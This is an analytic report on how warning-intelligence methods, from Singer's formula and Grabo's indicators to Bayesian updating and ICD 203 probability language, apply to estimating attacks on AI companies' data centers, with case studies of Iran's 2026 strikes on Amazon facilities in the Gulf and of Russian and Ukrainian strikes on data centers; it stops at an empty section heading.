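# Assessing the likelihood of coercive or sudden action against AI developers and compute facilities

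## How analysts estimate the chance of a sudden attack

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models in compute facilities, meaning data centers and their power and cooling systems. The term coercive action covers the ways governments and private groups can stop such a company, damage its facilities or make it change its plans. A government can use the law to order the company to hand over its technology or stop selling a service. Hackers, whether or not they work for a state, can disable a facility's control systems from another continent. Saboteurs can set fire to a transformer without making it obvious who did it. Armed forces can strike the building itself, as Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in 2026.

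Estimating the likelihood of such action is a form of warning intelligence, a field that developed in the United States early in the Cold War, when officials remembered Pearl Harbor and expected the next surprise attack to come from long-range bombers. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, describes the field's purpose as guarding a nation against surprise, and stresses that analysts report a threat in order to prompt a response. Most of the literature concerns tanks and infantry, and some of it applies poorly to data centers, but its accounts of past mistakes apply fairly well.

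A useful estimate names the actor, the target, the act and the period. An example is the chance that a particular government will use drones or explosives to damage at least one of a particular company's data centers in a particular country within 90 days. A sentence such as "AI data centers face a growing risk of attack" is nearly useless because it can hardly turn out to be wrong. Changing any of the four elements changes the estimate, sometimes enormously. If a clumsy attempt at hacking counts as an attack, for instance, somebody will almost certainly attack some data center this week. The period affects the estimate more than readers tend to notice. A steady 2% chance per 90 days comes to about 8% over a year and about a third over five years, so two analysts who seem to disagree may only be using different periods.

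Analysts using the traditional method look for changes in an opponent's posture that make dangerous activity more likely than before. This doesn't require them to know the day of an attack, though James Wirtz observes in *Indications and Warning in an Age of Uncertainty* (2013) that officials and the public have come to expect predictions of specific events, including who, where, how, when and why.

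### Capability, intention and Singer's formula

Capability is what an adversary is able to do to a given target with the means it has. Intention is what it has decided to do, or would decide to do in given circumstances. The political scientist J. David Singer (1958), in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, joined the two in a formula that security analysts still repeat:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

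Multiplying capability by intent is useful because the estimated threat is zero if either one is zero. France has missiles that could destroy a data center in Virginia, but nobody there plans for a French attack because France has no apparent intent to launch one. Someone who hates the data center but has only a laptop he barely knows how to use is also not much of a threat, though he could become one if he acquired better tools or weapons.

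Singer was writing about perception, and his formula works as a rough account of how governments come to feel threatened. It is much worse as a way to calculate a probability, partly because capability is usually not a probability itself. If ten missiles would be enough, a state with 200 suitable missiles is not twice as likely to attack as a state with 100.

The bigger problem is that capability and intention are not independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 50% chance of acquiring a weapon this year that can reach a certain facility. If it gets the weapon, the chance that it decides to attack is 40%. If it doesn't, the chance is only 2%, because its leaders would rarely consider an attack. The average chance of a hostile intention is therefore 21%. An analyst who multiplies 50% by 21% gets 10.5%, but the correct figure is 50% times 40%, or 20%, because the relevant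 intention is the one the state would have once it had the weapon. Cheap new weapons are therefore more worrying than the formula suggests, because they let an adversary carry out existing plans and also prompt it to make new ones.

Capability is also evidence of intention, because states do not usually pay for a major military buildup unless they expect to use it. Cynthia Grabo (2002) wrote the textbook *Anticipating Surprise* in the early 1970s, after two decades on the staff of the US government's warning committee. She argued that an extraordinary military buildup is often the single best sign that a state means to attack, and asked doubters to imagine the German high command looking at the Allied armies in Britain in the spring of 1944 and concluding that it could not judge their purpose.

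This argument depends on preparations being expensive. Moving a dozen divisions to a border is informative because it costs a great deal every day. A state that has found a way into a cooling plant's software can maintain that access for almost nothing, and satellites can't detect it. The state may keep the access for years without having decided whether to use it. The sign that Grabo trusted most is therefore largely missing for cyberattack and covert sabotage.

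She also attacked the common belief that analysts can count capabilities but can only guess at intentions. Most American estimates of the Chinese forces in Manchuria before the offensive of November 1950 were probably too low by half or more. In the 1950s, American analysts also considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force. In the Vietnam war, nobody seriously doubted that North Vietnam intended to supply its units in the South through Laos, but it was hard to work out how much got through.

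Grabo suggested that analysts ask five questions instead of weighing two factors: whether the leadership is committed to the objective, whether force could achieve it, whether the means exist, whether the political options have run out, and whether the risk is low or at least tolerable. If the answer to all five is yes, the probability of military action should be high. The fourth question, which Singer's formula obscures, matters for AI because a government that can get what it wants from a company with a court order has little reason to send saboteurs. A high chance of legal compulsion can therefore be a reason to estimate a low chance of force by the same government. A foreign government whose courts have no power over the company lacks this legal option.

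### What indicators can and cannot show

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if an attack is coming than if it is not. American intelligence agencies began listing indicators in about 1948, starting with the steps the Soviet Union would have to take, or probably would take, before going to war. According to Grabo, compilers draw on logic, long precedent, and their knowledge of the adversary's doctrine and its behavior in recent crises. Specialists call the item on the list an "indicator" and a report that the step is under way an "indication", though few people outside the field make this distinction.

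A list of warning signs for a compute facility might include officials who publicly name the operator as a legitimate target, a notice telling the hostile state's own citizens to leave the area, unexplained drones over the substation, and false job applicants who ask about the cooling system. Grabo warned that even a major war may involve only a small fraction of the items on a good list, and that collectors will see only a fraction of those. She helped make these lists for most of her career, and said that ticking off the items had never produced a warning. She put more faith in a chronology, in which the analyst enters every oddity under the date it happened rather than the date the report arrived. A chronology sometimes shows that events that looked unrelated when they were reported began in the same week.

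Warnings most often go wrong on timing. The Soviet Union mobilized units and sent them to the Czechoslovak border on 7 and 8 May 1968, and some waited in readiness for more than three months before invading on the night of 20 August. American analysts had judged the Soviet forces ready at about the start of August, but they began to emphasize the danger less after Moscow reached a shaky political agreement with Prague, even though the forces were still there and getting stronger. In Laos the following year, analysts forecast a North Vietnamese offensive every week for eight weeks from early October. They then dropped the forecast, which they still believed, because their readers had begun to ask where the offensive was, and the attack came in mid-February.

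Grabo concluded that strategic warning is a forecast of probable attack, not imminent attack. Analysts have a fair chance of judging whether an adversary is preparing to strike but a poor chance of predicting the date, so it is better to give a range of dates and explain why it is wide. Two quiet weeks are therefore weak evidence of safety while the means of attack remain in place.

Good warning can still fail to prevent surprise. Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador on 3 October 1950 that China would enter the Korean War if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel. UN troops first met Chinese soldiers in Korea on about 26 October. By 15 November the interagency committee in Washington had issued what Grabo considered a substantial warning of a major intervention. Nobody halted the advance or prepared a defense, and on 26 November the Chinese launched a massive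 offensive.

In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Richard Betts examined surprise attacks of the mid-twentieth century, including Pearl Harbor, Korea and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He concluded that surprise usually succeeds because political leaders do not believe the warning, not because intelligence services fail to give one. His earlier article, *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argued that leaders have no time for some of the standard remedies, and that others, such as worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, create new problems as they solve old ones.

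Grabo also blamed analysts. In her experience, most warning failures began with analysts who had not properly examined the information they already had, or who had examined it but would not commit themselves to a judgment. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, she asked a senior colleague why the intelligence agencies had never called an invasion probable despite so much evidence. He said they had been afraid of being wrong. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war also fits Betts's rule imperfectly, because the analysts themselves misjudged it. Batchelder writes in *Combating Surprise* (2022) that the official post-mortem called their work "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong." Leaders were at fault for their disbelief in several of these cases, but they had not always received a clear warning.

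The aftermath of the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia gives good support to Betts's doubt about worst-case analysis. Many of the people most surprised by the invasion suddenly became the most worried that the Soviet Union might also invade Romania, although Grabo found almost no sign of a Soviet troop buildup along the Romanian border. Anyone who estimates the danger to data centers shortly after the first missile strike on one will probably be tempted to overestimate it in the same way.

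Some officials wait for an unambiguous warning before they act. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that planning around such a warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. A data center operator who plans to move critical work abroad "once the threat is confirmed" runs the same risk.

### How leaders and intelligence services read intentions

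Leaders and analysts may also disagree because they look at different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), tested three accounts of how people judge an adversary's long-term political intentions. The first is that they look at actions that require a real sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, because a state with bad intentions can say the same things as any other state. The second is that they look at military capabilities, especially large changes in them. The third, her own account, is selective attention, which holds that people notice what their expectations and jobs have prepared them to notice.

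She examined British judgments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American judgments of the Soviet Union during the Carter administration and Reagan's second term, using more than 30,000 archival documents and interviews with former officials. Selective attention best explained these judgments. Leaders gave great weight to vivid, personal information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, even though the other side could create such impressions without giving anything up. Intelligence services gave priority to the adversary's military inventory, which they had spent years learning to count. Prior beliefs also mattered, since a hawk could mistake a genuine concession for a trick.

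Yarhi-Milo's findings give readers a reason to check what an assessment is based on. A president who declares that a foreign leader would never attack an American data center may be relying on a friendly meeting with that leader, and an intelligence service's report that the danger is growing may be based on a count of missiles that the other side bought for some other purpose. Yarhi-Milo did not examine whose assessments were right, and her three cases about great powers cannot settle how a government would read a rival's plans for sabotage.

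### Updating an estimate

Analysts who estimate the probability of an attack usually start with a base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in comparable cases, and adjust it as evidence arrives. Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an indicator is to appear when an attack is coming than when one is not.

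In an invented example, a hostile state has a 2% chance of attacking a certain cluster of data centers in any 90-day period. Out of 1,000 such periods, 20 contain an attack and 980 do not. The state now tells its citizens to leave the area, which it does before 30% of attacks and in 5% of the periods without one. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6. The state gives this notice in 6 of the 20 periods with an attack and 49 of the 980 without one, so an attack follows in 6 cases out of 55. This raises the estimate from 2% to about 11%.

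Next, satellite images show launchers moving to forward positions, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds are now 2/98 × 6 × 4 = 0.49, or a probability of about 33%.

That last step is valid only if the second indicator is independent of the first, meaning that, whether or not an attack is coming, the notice makes the launcher movement neither more nor less likely. Suppose the second item is instead a newspaper story whose only source is the evacuation notice. Once the notice is out, the story is equally likely to appear whether or not an attack is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 11%. In a crisis, analysts can easily mistake a repeated report for confirmation. Grabo describes analysts buried in situation reports that repeated raw data they had received 48 hours earlier.

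People tend to forget that the ratio also depends on how often the indicator appears when no attack follows. For at least a year before June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that North Korea would attack the South on a stated date. The report for June was right, but Grabo thought analysts had no reason to give it more weight than the others. When a source predicts war every month, each prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1, including the one that turns out to be right.

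The absence of an expected warning sign is also evidence. If the evacuation notice precedes 30% of attacks and does not appear, the estimate should fall slightly, from 2% to about 1.5%. Grabo suspected that analysts who used the method would neglect such negative evidence. She also doubted that it would protect them from deception and thought it might make them more vulnerable. In the days before it attacked Egypt in June 1967, Israel gave several thousand soldiers weekend leave, and its defense minister said publicly that the country would rely on diplomacy for the present. An analyst who put those facts into the formula at face value would have lowered the estimated chance of war just before it began.

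Grabo reports two attempts to test the method on real evidence, both made after the event. Bayes' theorem gave odds of 3 to 1 in favor of major Chinese intervention when applied to what analysts knew in mid-November 1950, when many officials were convinced it would not happen. Grabo guessed that the analysts who had done the most research would have said 5 to 1. For the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the calculation gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles in mid-September, and even odds by the end of the first week of October, about a week before American intelligence discovered them. Even odds would have been a strong reason to send a reconnaissance plane to check. But Grabo was wary of such exercises because people who reconstruct a crisis afterward tend to leave out the irrelevant reports that the original analysts had to read.

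In estimates of the chance of an attack on an AI company, the weakest number is the starting probability. The two independent indicators above multiply the odds by 24, which raises a starting probability of 0.5% to 11%, 2% to 33%, and 5% to 56%. With so few past attacks on compute facilities, a reasonable person could defend any of these starting points. The likelihood ratios are also guesses, and Grabo noted that an analyst who dislikes the result can adjust them until it feels right. She valued the method mainly because it forces people to say which piece of evidence they disagree about. That seems to be its main value here too, and a figure such as 33% should be treated as a rough estimate.

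### When a warning changes the outcome

A warning can alter the event it predicts, so a correct warning can later look false. This is called the warning paradox. For example, after an analyst predicts an attack, the target may disperse its equipment and alert its air defenses, and the attacker may call off the operation because it has lost the advantage of surprise. Grabo adds in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings tend to go unnoticed because an event that did not happen attracts no attention.

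In Grabo's best example, the United States is the potential attacker. It did not bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, and some people inferred that nobody could have known what it intended. Grabo disagreed. She thought the Soviet Union removed the missiles because it correctly judged that an attack was likely, and that canceling an attack does not show that it was never intended.

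The paradox distorts the records analysts learn from. If they count only the attacks that took place, the most useful indicators look unreliable, because those indicators led targets to protect themselves. The paradox also makes it easy to excuse a false alarm by claiming that the warning averted an attack. A forecaster who makes this claim should have some evidence, such as forces that assembled and then withdrew or a plan that surfaced later. Without it, the sensible conclusion is usually that the warning was a false alarm. Some warnings succeed only in part, as when the target moves its servers but loses the building, so Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, grades warnings on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. Analysts can reduce these problems by stating the condition with the estimate, such as an 11% chance of attack within 90 days if the operator changes nothing.

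How much warning analysts can get depends partly on why the attacker would strike. An attack is preemptive if the attacker believes a rival is about to strike first, and preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from gaining an advantage in the future. Israel's attack in 1967 is usually classed as preemptive. Egypt had closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli shipping on 22 May, both sides had mobilized, and American intelligence had concluded before June that Israel could attack successfully with little or no warning. In such a crisis, analysts watch both armies day by day.

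A preventive attacker is in less of a hurry. It can strike when tensions are low, and it times its attack according to the rival's progress, or what it believes about that progress. To foresee a preventive attack on an AI laboratory, an analyst would therefore have to follow the laboratory as closely as the attacker does and ask when a foreign government might decide that time was running out. The level of AI ability that would trigger such a decision may be hard for outsiders to see.

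### Words for probabilities

Most readers of intelligence reports see a phrase such as "unlikely" rather than a calculation, and people understand such phrases very differently. The US intelligence agencies therefore share a scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its modern form in 2015. It gives two sets of phrases for seven ranges of probability.

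| Phrase | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The words have not always had these values. Grabo reprints an older scale associated with Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, on which "probable" covered 60 to 90%. Analysts who follow ICD 203 must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that an attack is very unlikely, or low confidence that it is likely. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, and a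 sentence that mixes them usually leaves the reader unclear about both.

The ICD 203 scale is coarse in the range where the probability of an attack on a data center is likely to fall. In the invented example, the chance of an attack within 90 days rose from 2% to 11% and then to 33%, while the scale's phrase for it changed from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely" to "unlikely". An official who reads only the phrases will be reassured each time, even though the chance rose more than sixteenfold.

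Grabo argued that the importance of a warning depends on what would happen if it came true, as well as on the odds. An even chance that a neighboring country will invade is a more serious warning than an even chance that it will finish a road to the border within a year. The owner of a data center who reads that an attack is "very unlikely" should ask for the figure behind the phrase. It could be 6% or 19%, and a second site in another country may be worth paying for at 19% but not at 6%.

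## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. Iran retaliated with hundreds of ballistic missiles and drones, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, and its targets included Gulf states that host American forces. Within two days, Iranian drones had damaged three data centers in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents servers and storage to banks, governments and software companies. DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* calls this possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centers in wartime.

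### What happened on March 1 and 2

In its first public account, AWS said vaguely that "objects" had struck one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, late afternoon locally, and started a fire. Firefighters then cut power to the building, according to the company notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

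The disruption in Bahrain began about 17 hours later. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a time-stamped copy of the company's log, starts at 05:56 UTC on March 2. That was still the evening of March 1 on the American West Coast, which may be why press accounts often give March 1 for all three sites. AWS at first described the Bahrain fault as "a localized power issue". It did not confirm the drone strikes until 00:22 UTC on March 3, a day and a half after the first impact. Drones had hit two facilities in the UAE directly, and another had struck close to a facility in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

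AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are physically separate data centers or clusters of data centers. If a fire or power cut disables one zone, the others can take over. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the usual recovery plans, which rely on the other zones. Banking, payment, delivery and business software services failed across the region.

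AWS then suffered more damage in Bahrain. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) cites a Reuters report from about March 24 that the region had been disrupted for the second time that month amid drone activity. In April, AWS lost a second availability zone in Bahrain, and the whole region went offline.

### Whether Iran chose the Bahrain site

Iran's Fars News Agency claimed on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility because such centers support the American military. The American military does use AWS. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that this use includes running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for some intelligence functions, and the DeepLearning.AI article specifies the unclassified version of Claude. Neither article shows that the damaged servers in Bahrain did any of this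 work, and the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. AWS said drones caused the damage but did not comment on Iran's reasons.

Fars made its claim about the only one of the three sites that the drones had not hit directly. Iran may have aimed at that site and missed, or it may have aimed at something else nearby and found it useful to claim the damage afterward. The two direct hits in the UAE are better evidence that Iran hit the data centers deliberately, because stray drones would be unlikely to hit two buildings belonging to the same company, though it could happen in a bombardment of this size.

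A forecaster needs to know whether Iran hit the data centers in March deliberately or by accident. If the hits were accidents, the danger to a data center depends mainly on how much Iran fires at other targets nearby. If they were deliberate, the danger also depends on who rents the servers and how well Iran knows this, and a site far from any base could still be at risk. The April strike on Amazon, which Iran also claimed, makes it more likely that the March strikes were deliberate.

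In *Data Center Warfare* (Modern War Institute, June 2026), Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College assume that Iran chose its targets. They argue that Iran could punish important American companies and the Gulf organizations that used their servers, while threatening further strikes unless it got its way. Data centers suit this purpose because they are large, expensive and fixed in place, and an attacker who cannot reach the building may be able to reach its power or water supply. A single hit also harms every customer hosted there. These features explain why a military planner would find data centers attractive targets, but Vogt and Kollars infer Iran's purposes largely from the effects of the strikes and offer no evidence from inside the Iranian government.

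They also expect data centers to become more attractive targets as companies build enormous campuses that concentrate economic and military value in a few places. They think the United States and China have some protection against all but the most aggressive attacks because most of their data centers will be at home. The Gulf sites lacked this protection because Iran could hit an important American company without hitting American soil.

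### What an analyst could have said on February 28

Suppose an analyst had estimated, on the evening of February 28, the chance that Iran would damage an American-owned data center in the Gulf within 30 days. Iran's capability would have been the easiest part to assess. Manama, Dubai and Abu Dhabi all lie within about 250 km of the Iranian coast, and even cautious estimates give Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone a range of 1,000 km or more. Iran also had ballistic missiles.

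The analyst had good reason to expect some kind of retaliation. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in January 2020 and at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, each time after an American attack. The death of its supreme leader gave it a stronger motive than it had on either occasion. But both earlier targets were military, so those strikes gave the analyst no reason to expect an attack on a company that hosts commercial services such as banking apps.

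Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* describes one possible precedent, claiming that Iran hit a Microsoft data center in Beersheba, Israel, during the war of June 2025. It quotes the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that runs much of Iran's missile and drone program, as arguing that Microsoft's collaboration with the Israeli military made it more than a civilian company. This is a brief account by a single commentator, and it is hard to reconcile with the belief that the strikes of March 2026 were the first of their kind. But even if the Beersheba building was not a data center, the IRGC's argument should have concerned data center owners in the Gulf, because it applied equally well to Amazon.

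A count of earlier attacks on large commercial cloud providers therefore gave a base rate at or near zero, which was of little use. The analyst would have done better to break the question into parts. The following numbers are invented. A week before the war, the chance of a major American attack within 30 days might have been 15%. The chance that Iran would then fire on the Gulf states might have been 80%, and the chance that its fire would damage at least one American-owned data center 10%. Multiplying the three gives 1.2%. The start of the war, without any news about data centers, would have raised the first probability to 100% and the estimate to 8%.

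A careful analyst would probably have told Amazon on February 28 that a strike was very unlikely, and drones hit its buildings the next afternoon. An estimate of 8% could still have been sound, since events with that probability happen about one time in twelve. AWS began advising customers to copy their data out of Bahrain on March 2, after the damage there. An 8% risk would have justified the same advice on February 28, because copying data costs little compared with losing it.

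Kristian Alexander, a researcher at the Rabdan Security and Defence Institute in Abu Dhabi, said the strikes confirmed "what was already in every serious threat model". That may be true of models that list everything that could go wrong, but listing an event as possible is a much weaker claim than giving its probability. Amazon's customers had clearly not planned for the loss of two zones in one day.

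### How much Iran's threats predicted

Around the end of March, Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets. Vogt and Kollars name AWS, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Oracle among them, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026) adds Nvidia and Apple. On April 1 an Iranian strike reportedly damaged an Amazon facility in Bahrain. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the Bahraini interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises but would not name the company, and that Amazon declined to comment. The IRGC claimed the attack the next day.

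Iran seems to have issued its list of threatened companies before the April 1 strike, though accounts differ. Vogt and Kollars place the list after the March strikes and after a later attack that damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. But the IRGC statement quoted in Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* refers to an earlier warning about what would happen if "the assassinations" of Iranians continued. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) also mentions an Iranian statement on March 31, the day before the strike. If the list came before April 1, it was a real warning, followed almost at once by an attack; otherwise it would partly describe what Iran had already been doing for a month.

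Even if the list had been issued in time, it would have been a poor guide to which company was in danger, because it included so many of the large data center owners. Vogt and Kollars report damage to only two of the 18 companies, Amazon and Oracle. Assuming that Iran would hit Amazon again would have been a better guide, although one repeated target is too little evidence for a general rule.

Later in April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. The cluster is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners, including OpenAI. The video showed a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center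 plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published in The Straits Times).

News reports up to early December 2026 describe no strike on the campus. Iran may have been bluffing, it may have wanted to keep the threat in reserve because it could no longer use it after destroying the campus, or air defenses may have stopped an attack that nobody reported. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war, so the campus would be in some danger even if Iran had never mentioned it. The video is good evidence that Iran knew the campus's location, but much weaker evidence that it intended to attack.

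The two sides signed a ceasefire in June, but it soon collapsed. On July 21 the IRGC announced that its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) found no response from Bahraini, American or Amazon officials. The IRGC described the attack as retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Later in July the IRGC claimed, again without confirmation, to have destroyed an Amazon "intelligence data centre" in Bahrain, according to NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain*.

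These July claims are unusually hard to check. A strike on a working data center causes an outage that thousands of customers notice within minutes, but AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so another strike would not have caused one. AWS's later notice on Bahrain, reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, refers to damage in March and a further disruption in April but does not mention July. A base rate compiled from Iranian announcements would include at least two more attacks than one based only on damage that Amazon or Bahrain had acknowledged. The cautious course is to leave the July claims out of the count and note that they might be true.

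Iran's threats look like weak evidence about which site it would hit and when. The March strikes came before any of its reported threats against Amazon, and the Stargate threat had led to nothing after eight months. Iran struck in March after the American and Israeli assault, in April after what it called assassinations, and, if its claims are true, in July after the strikes on Darkhovin. An analyst would have learned more from watching for imminent American and Israeli actions than from reading Iranian statements.

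### The warnings of October and November

In mid-October Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region would be destroyed if war broke out again. By his own estimate, these assets are worth more than $2 trillion. Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure* quotes him as saying that Iran had "not yet" put such facilities on its list of targets. The remark is odd because Iran's forces had declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets in the spring and claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. He may have meant facilities that Iran had so far left alone, or wanted to present an old threat as new.

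Rezaei repeated the warning in an interview that CNN published at the end of November. This time he spoke of data centers that American companies were still building in the region, and predicted an economic crisis in the United States worse than the one in 1929. He named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack. Experts whom CNN consulted doubted the prediction, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). Much of the financial damage could fall instead on the Gulf countries, which are investing in AI to depend less on oil and gas. If the experts are right, such an attack would put less pressure on Washington than Rezaei suggested, but Iran's leaders may still base their decision on his prediction.

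Both warnings were conditional. Rezaei said what Iran would do if the United States resumed the war, so his statement is evidence about the chance of a strike if war resumes, but little evidence about whether it will. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of full-scale war resuming by the end of the year is 15%, and that the chance of Iran then damaging an American-owned data center is 60%, a high figure because Iran has done so before. The estimated chance of such damage is then 9%, ignoring attacks that might come without a full-scale war. If Rezaei's interview persuades the analyst to raise the 60% to 70%, the estimate rises only to 10.5%. If the analyst instead learns that the president has ordered an attack and raises the 15% to 90%, the estimate rises to 54%.

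The evidence about a new war was mixed at the start of December. La Nouvelle Tribune relays a CNN report, based on two American officials, that US forces could begin major operations within 96 hours of an order and that the decision would come before the end of the year. Trump had said in November that he was "highly unlikely" to need to give such an order if talks made progress. The United States kept up its naval blockade of Iran, and Rezaei said his country was preparing to break it. On November 29, American forces attacked an Iranian unmanned vessel that was laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to UNN's *Iran threatens the United States with "the biggest economic crisis"*. Small clashes like this could restart the war even if no one in Washington decides to.

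A data center operator that waits until the first bombs fall on Iran might therefore have only about a day to move its customers' data. The order would presumably be secret, and in the spring the first drone hit an Amazon building the day after the American and Israeli attack began.

### How Amazon and the Emirates revised their plans

Spending by people who own or rent data centers is some evidence of how they estimate the risk. After the first zone failed in March, most of AWS's customers in Bahrain took its advice and moved their work to other regions, so they had already left when the second zone failed in April. The warning did not prevent the damage, but it greatly reduced customers' losses.

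AWS was slow to grasp how bad the damage was. On March 2 it expected the repairs in Bahrain to take at least a day. On April 30 it said that restoring its operations in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On September 15 it announced that some of the data was permanently lost. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS could not restore anything that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, and the permanent loss in the UAE was confined to the zone that the "objects" had struck on March 1. Work on the other two UAE zones continued.

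The harm was much greater than Amazon's early statements suggested, and a few drones caused more than a brief interruption. Amazon still did not announce a withdrawal. It said it was replacing the affected equipment in the UAE and promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. Its managers apparently think the UAE is worth the risk of another attack, though they may be reluctant to conclude otherwise because Amazon has already invested so much there.

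Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the Emirati government was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, originally planned as a single site of ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. Construction of the first phase, Stargate UAE, was expected to go ahead with some added protection against air attack. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details.

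In the Iranian press, Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) cites the Reuters report but overstates it, describing a plan likely to be revised as one the UAE is already "dismantling". It adds no independent evidence of the danger.

Splitting the campus into several sites can make it less likely that a war destroys all of its capacity, but more likely that it destroys some. Suppose a single large site has a 10% chance of destruction in a war. If the government instead builds five sites a fifth of the size, each with an independent 10% chance of destruction, the chance of losing at least one rises to 41%, while the chance of losing all five falls to 0.001%. The average loss is still 10% of total capacity. In a real war, an enemy that attacks one site will probably attack others, so the risks would not be independent and the chance of losing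 everything would be higher than 0.001%. A government might still sensibly accept a greater chance of losing one site to reduce the chance of losing them all.

Insurance prices would be a more direct sign of what people with money at stake believe. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. An insurer that expects to profit from charging 2% of a building's value for a year's cover against total loss presumably puts the chance of that loss below 2%. But premiums can also rise after an attack because fewer insurers are willing to sell, so a doubled price would not prove that the danger had doubled.

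## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on data centers

Six months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, data centers became regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In mid-September 2026, Russia began a series of attacks on commercial data centers and telecom sites in Kyiv. In October, Ukraine sent drones against five data centers inside Russia, including two that held supercomputers on which Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, trains its AI models.

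### Russia's campaign in September

Russian forces had rarely hit Ukrainian data centers before September. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* lists a missile that destroyed a backup government data center in Kyiv in February 2022 and an attack that damaged another major one in July 2026. The September attacks came much closer together. The first damaged a data center belonging to BeMobile, and another damaged De Novo's on September 17. The attacks did little harm to users because most customers' work could move to backup sites.

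The next attacks caused more disruption. On September 23 a strike disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. A day later Russia destroyed a data center that housed equipment of the hosting company MiroHost. On September 25 it damaged Datagroup and Cosmonova sites. A second hit put the Cosmonova site out of operation, which interrupted several television channels.

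Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a "mandatory digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Its defense ministry said the sites gave the Ukrainian military internet access and processed Ukrainian intelligence. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Russia wanted to weaken Ukraine's economy after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Both explanations may be right, since the same cables and servers carry military and civilian traffic.

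### Five strikes in eleven days

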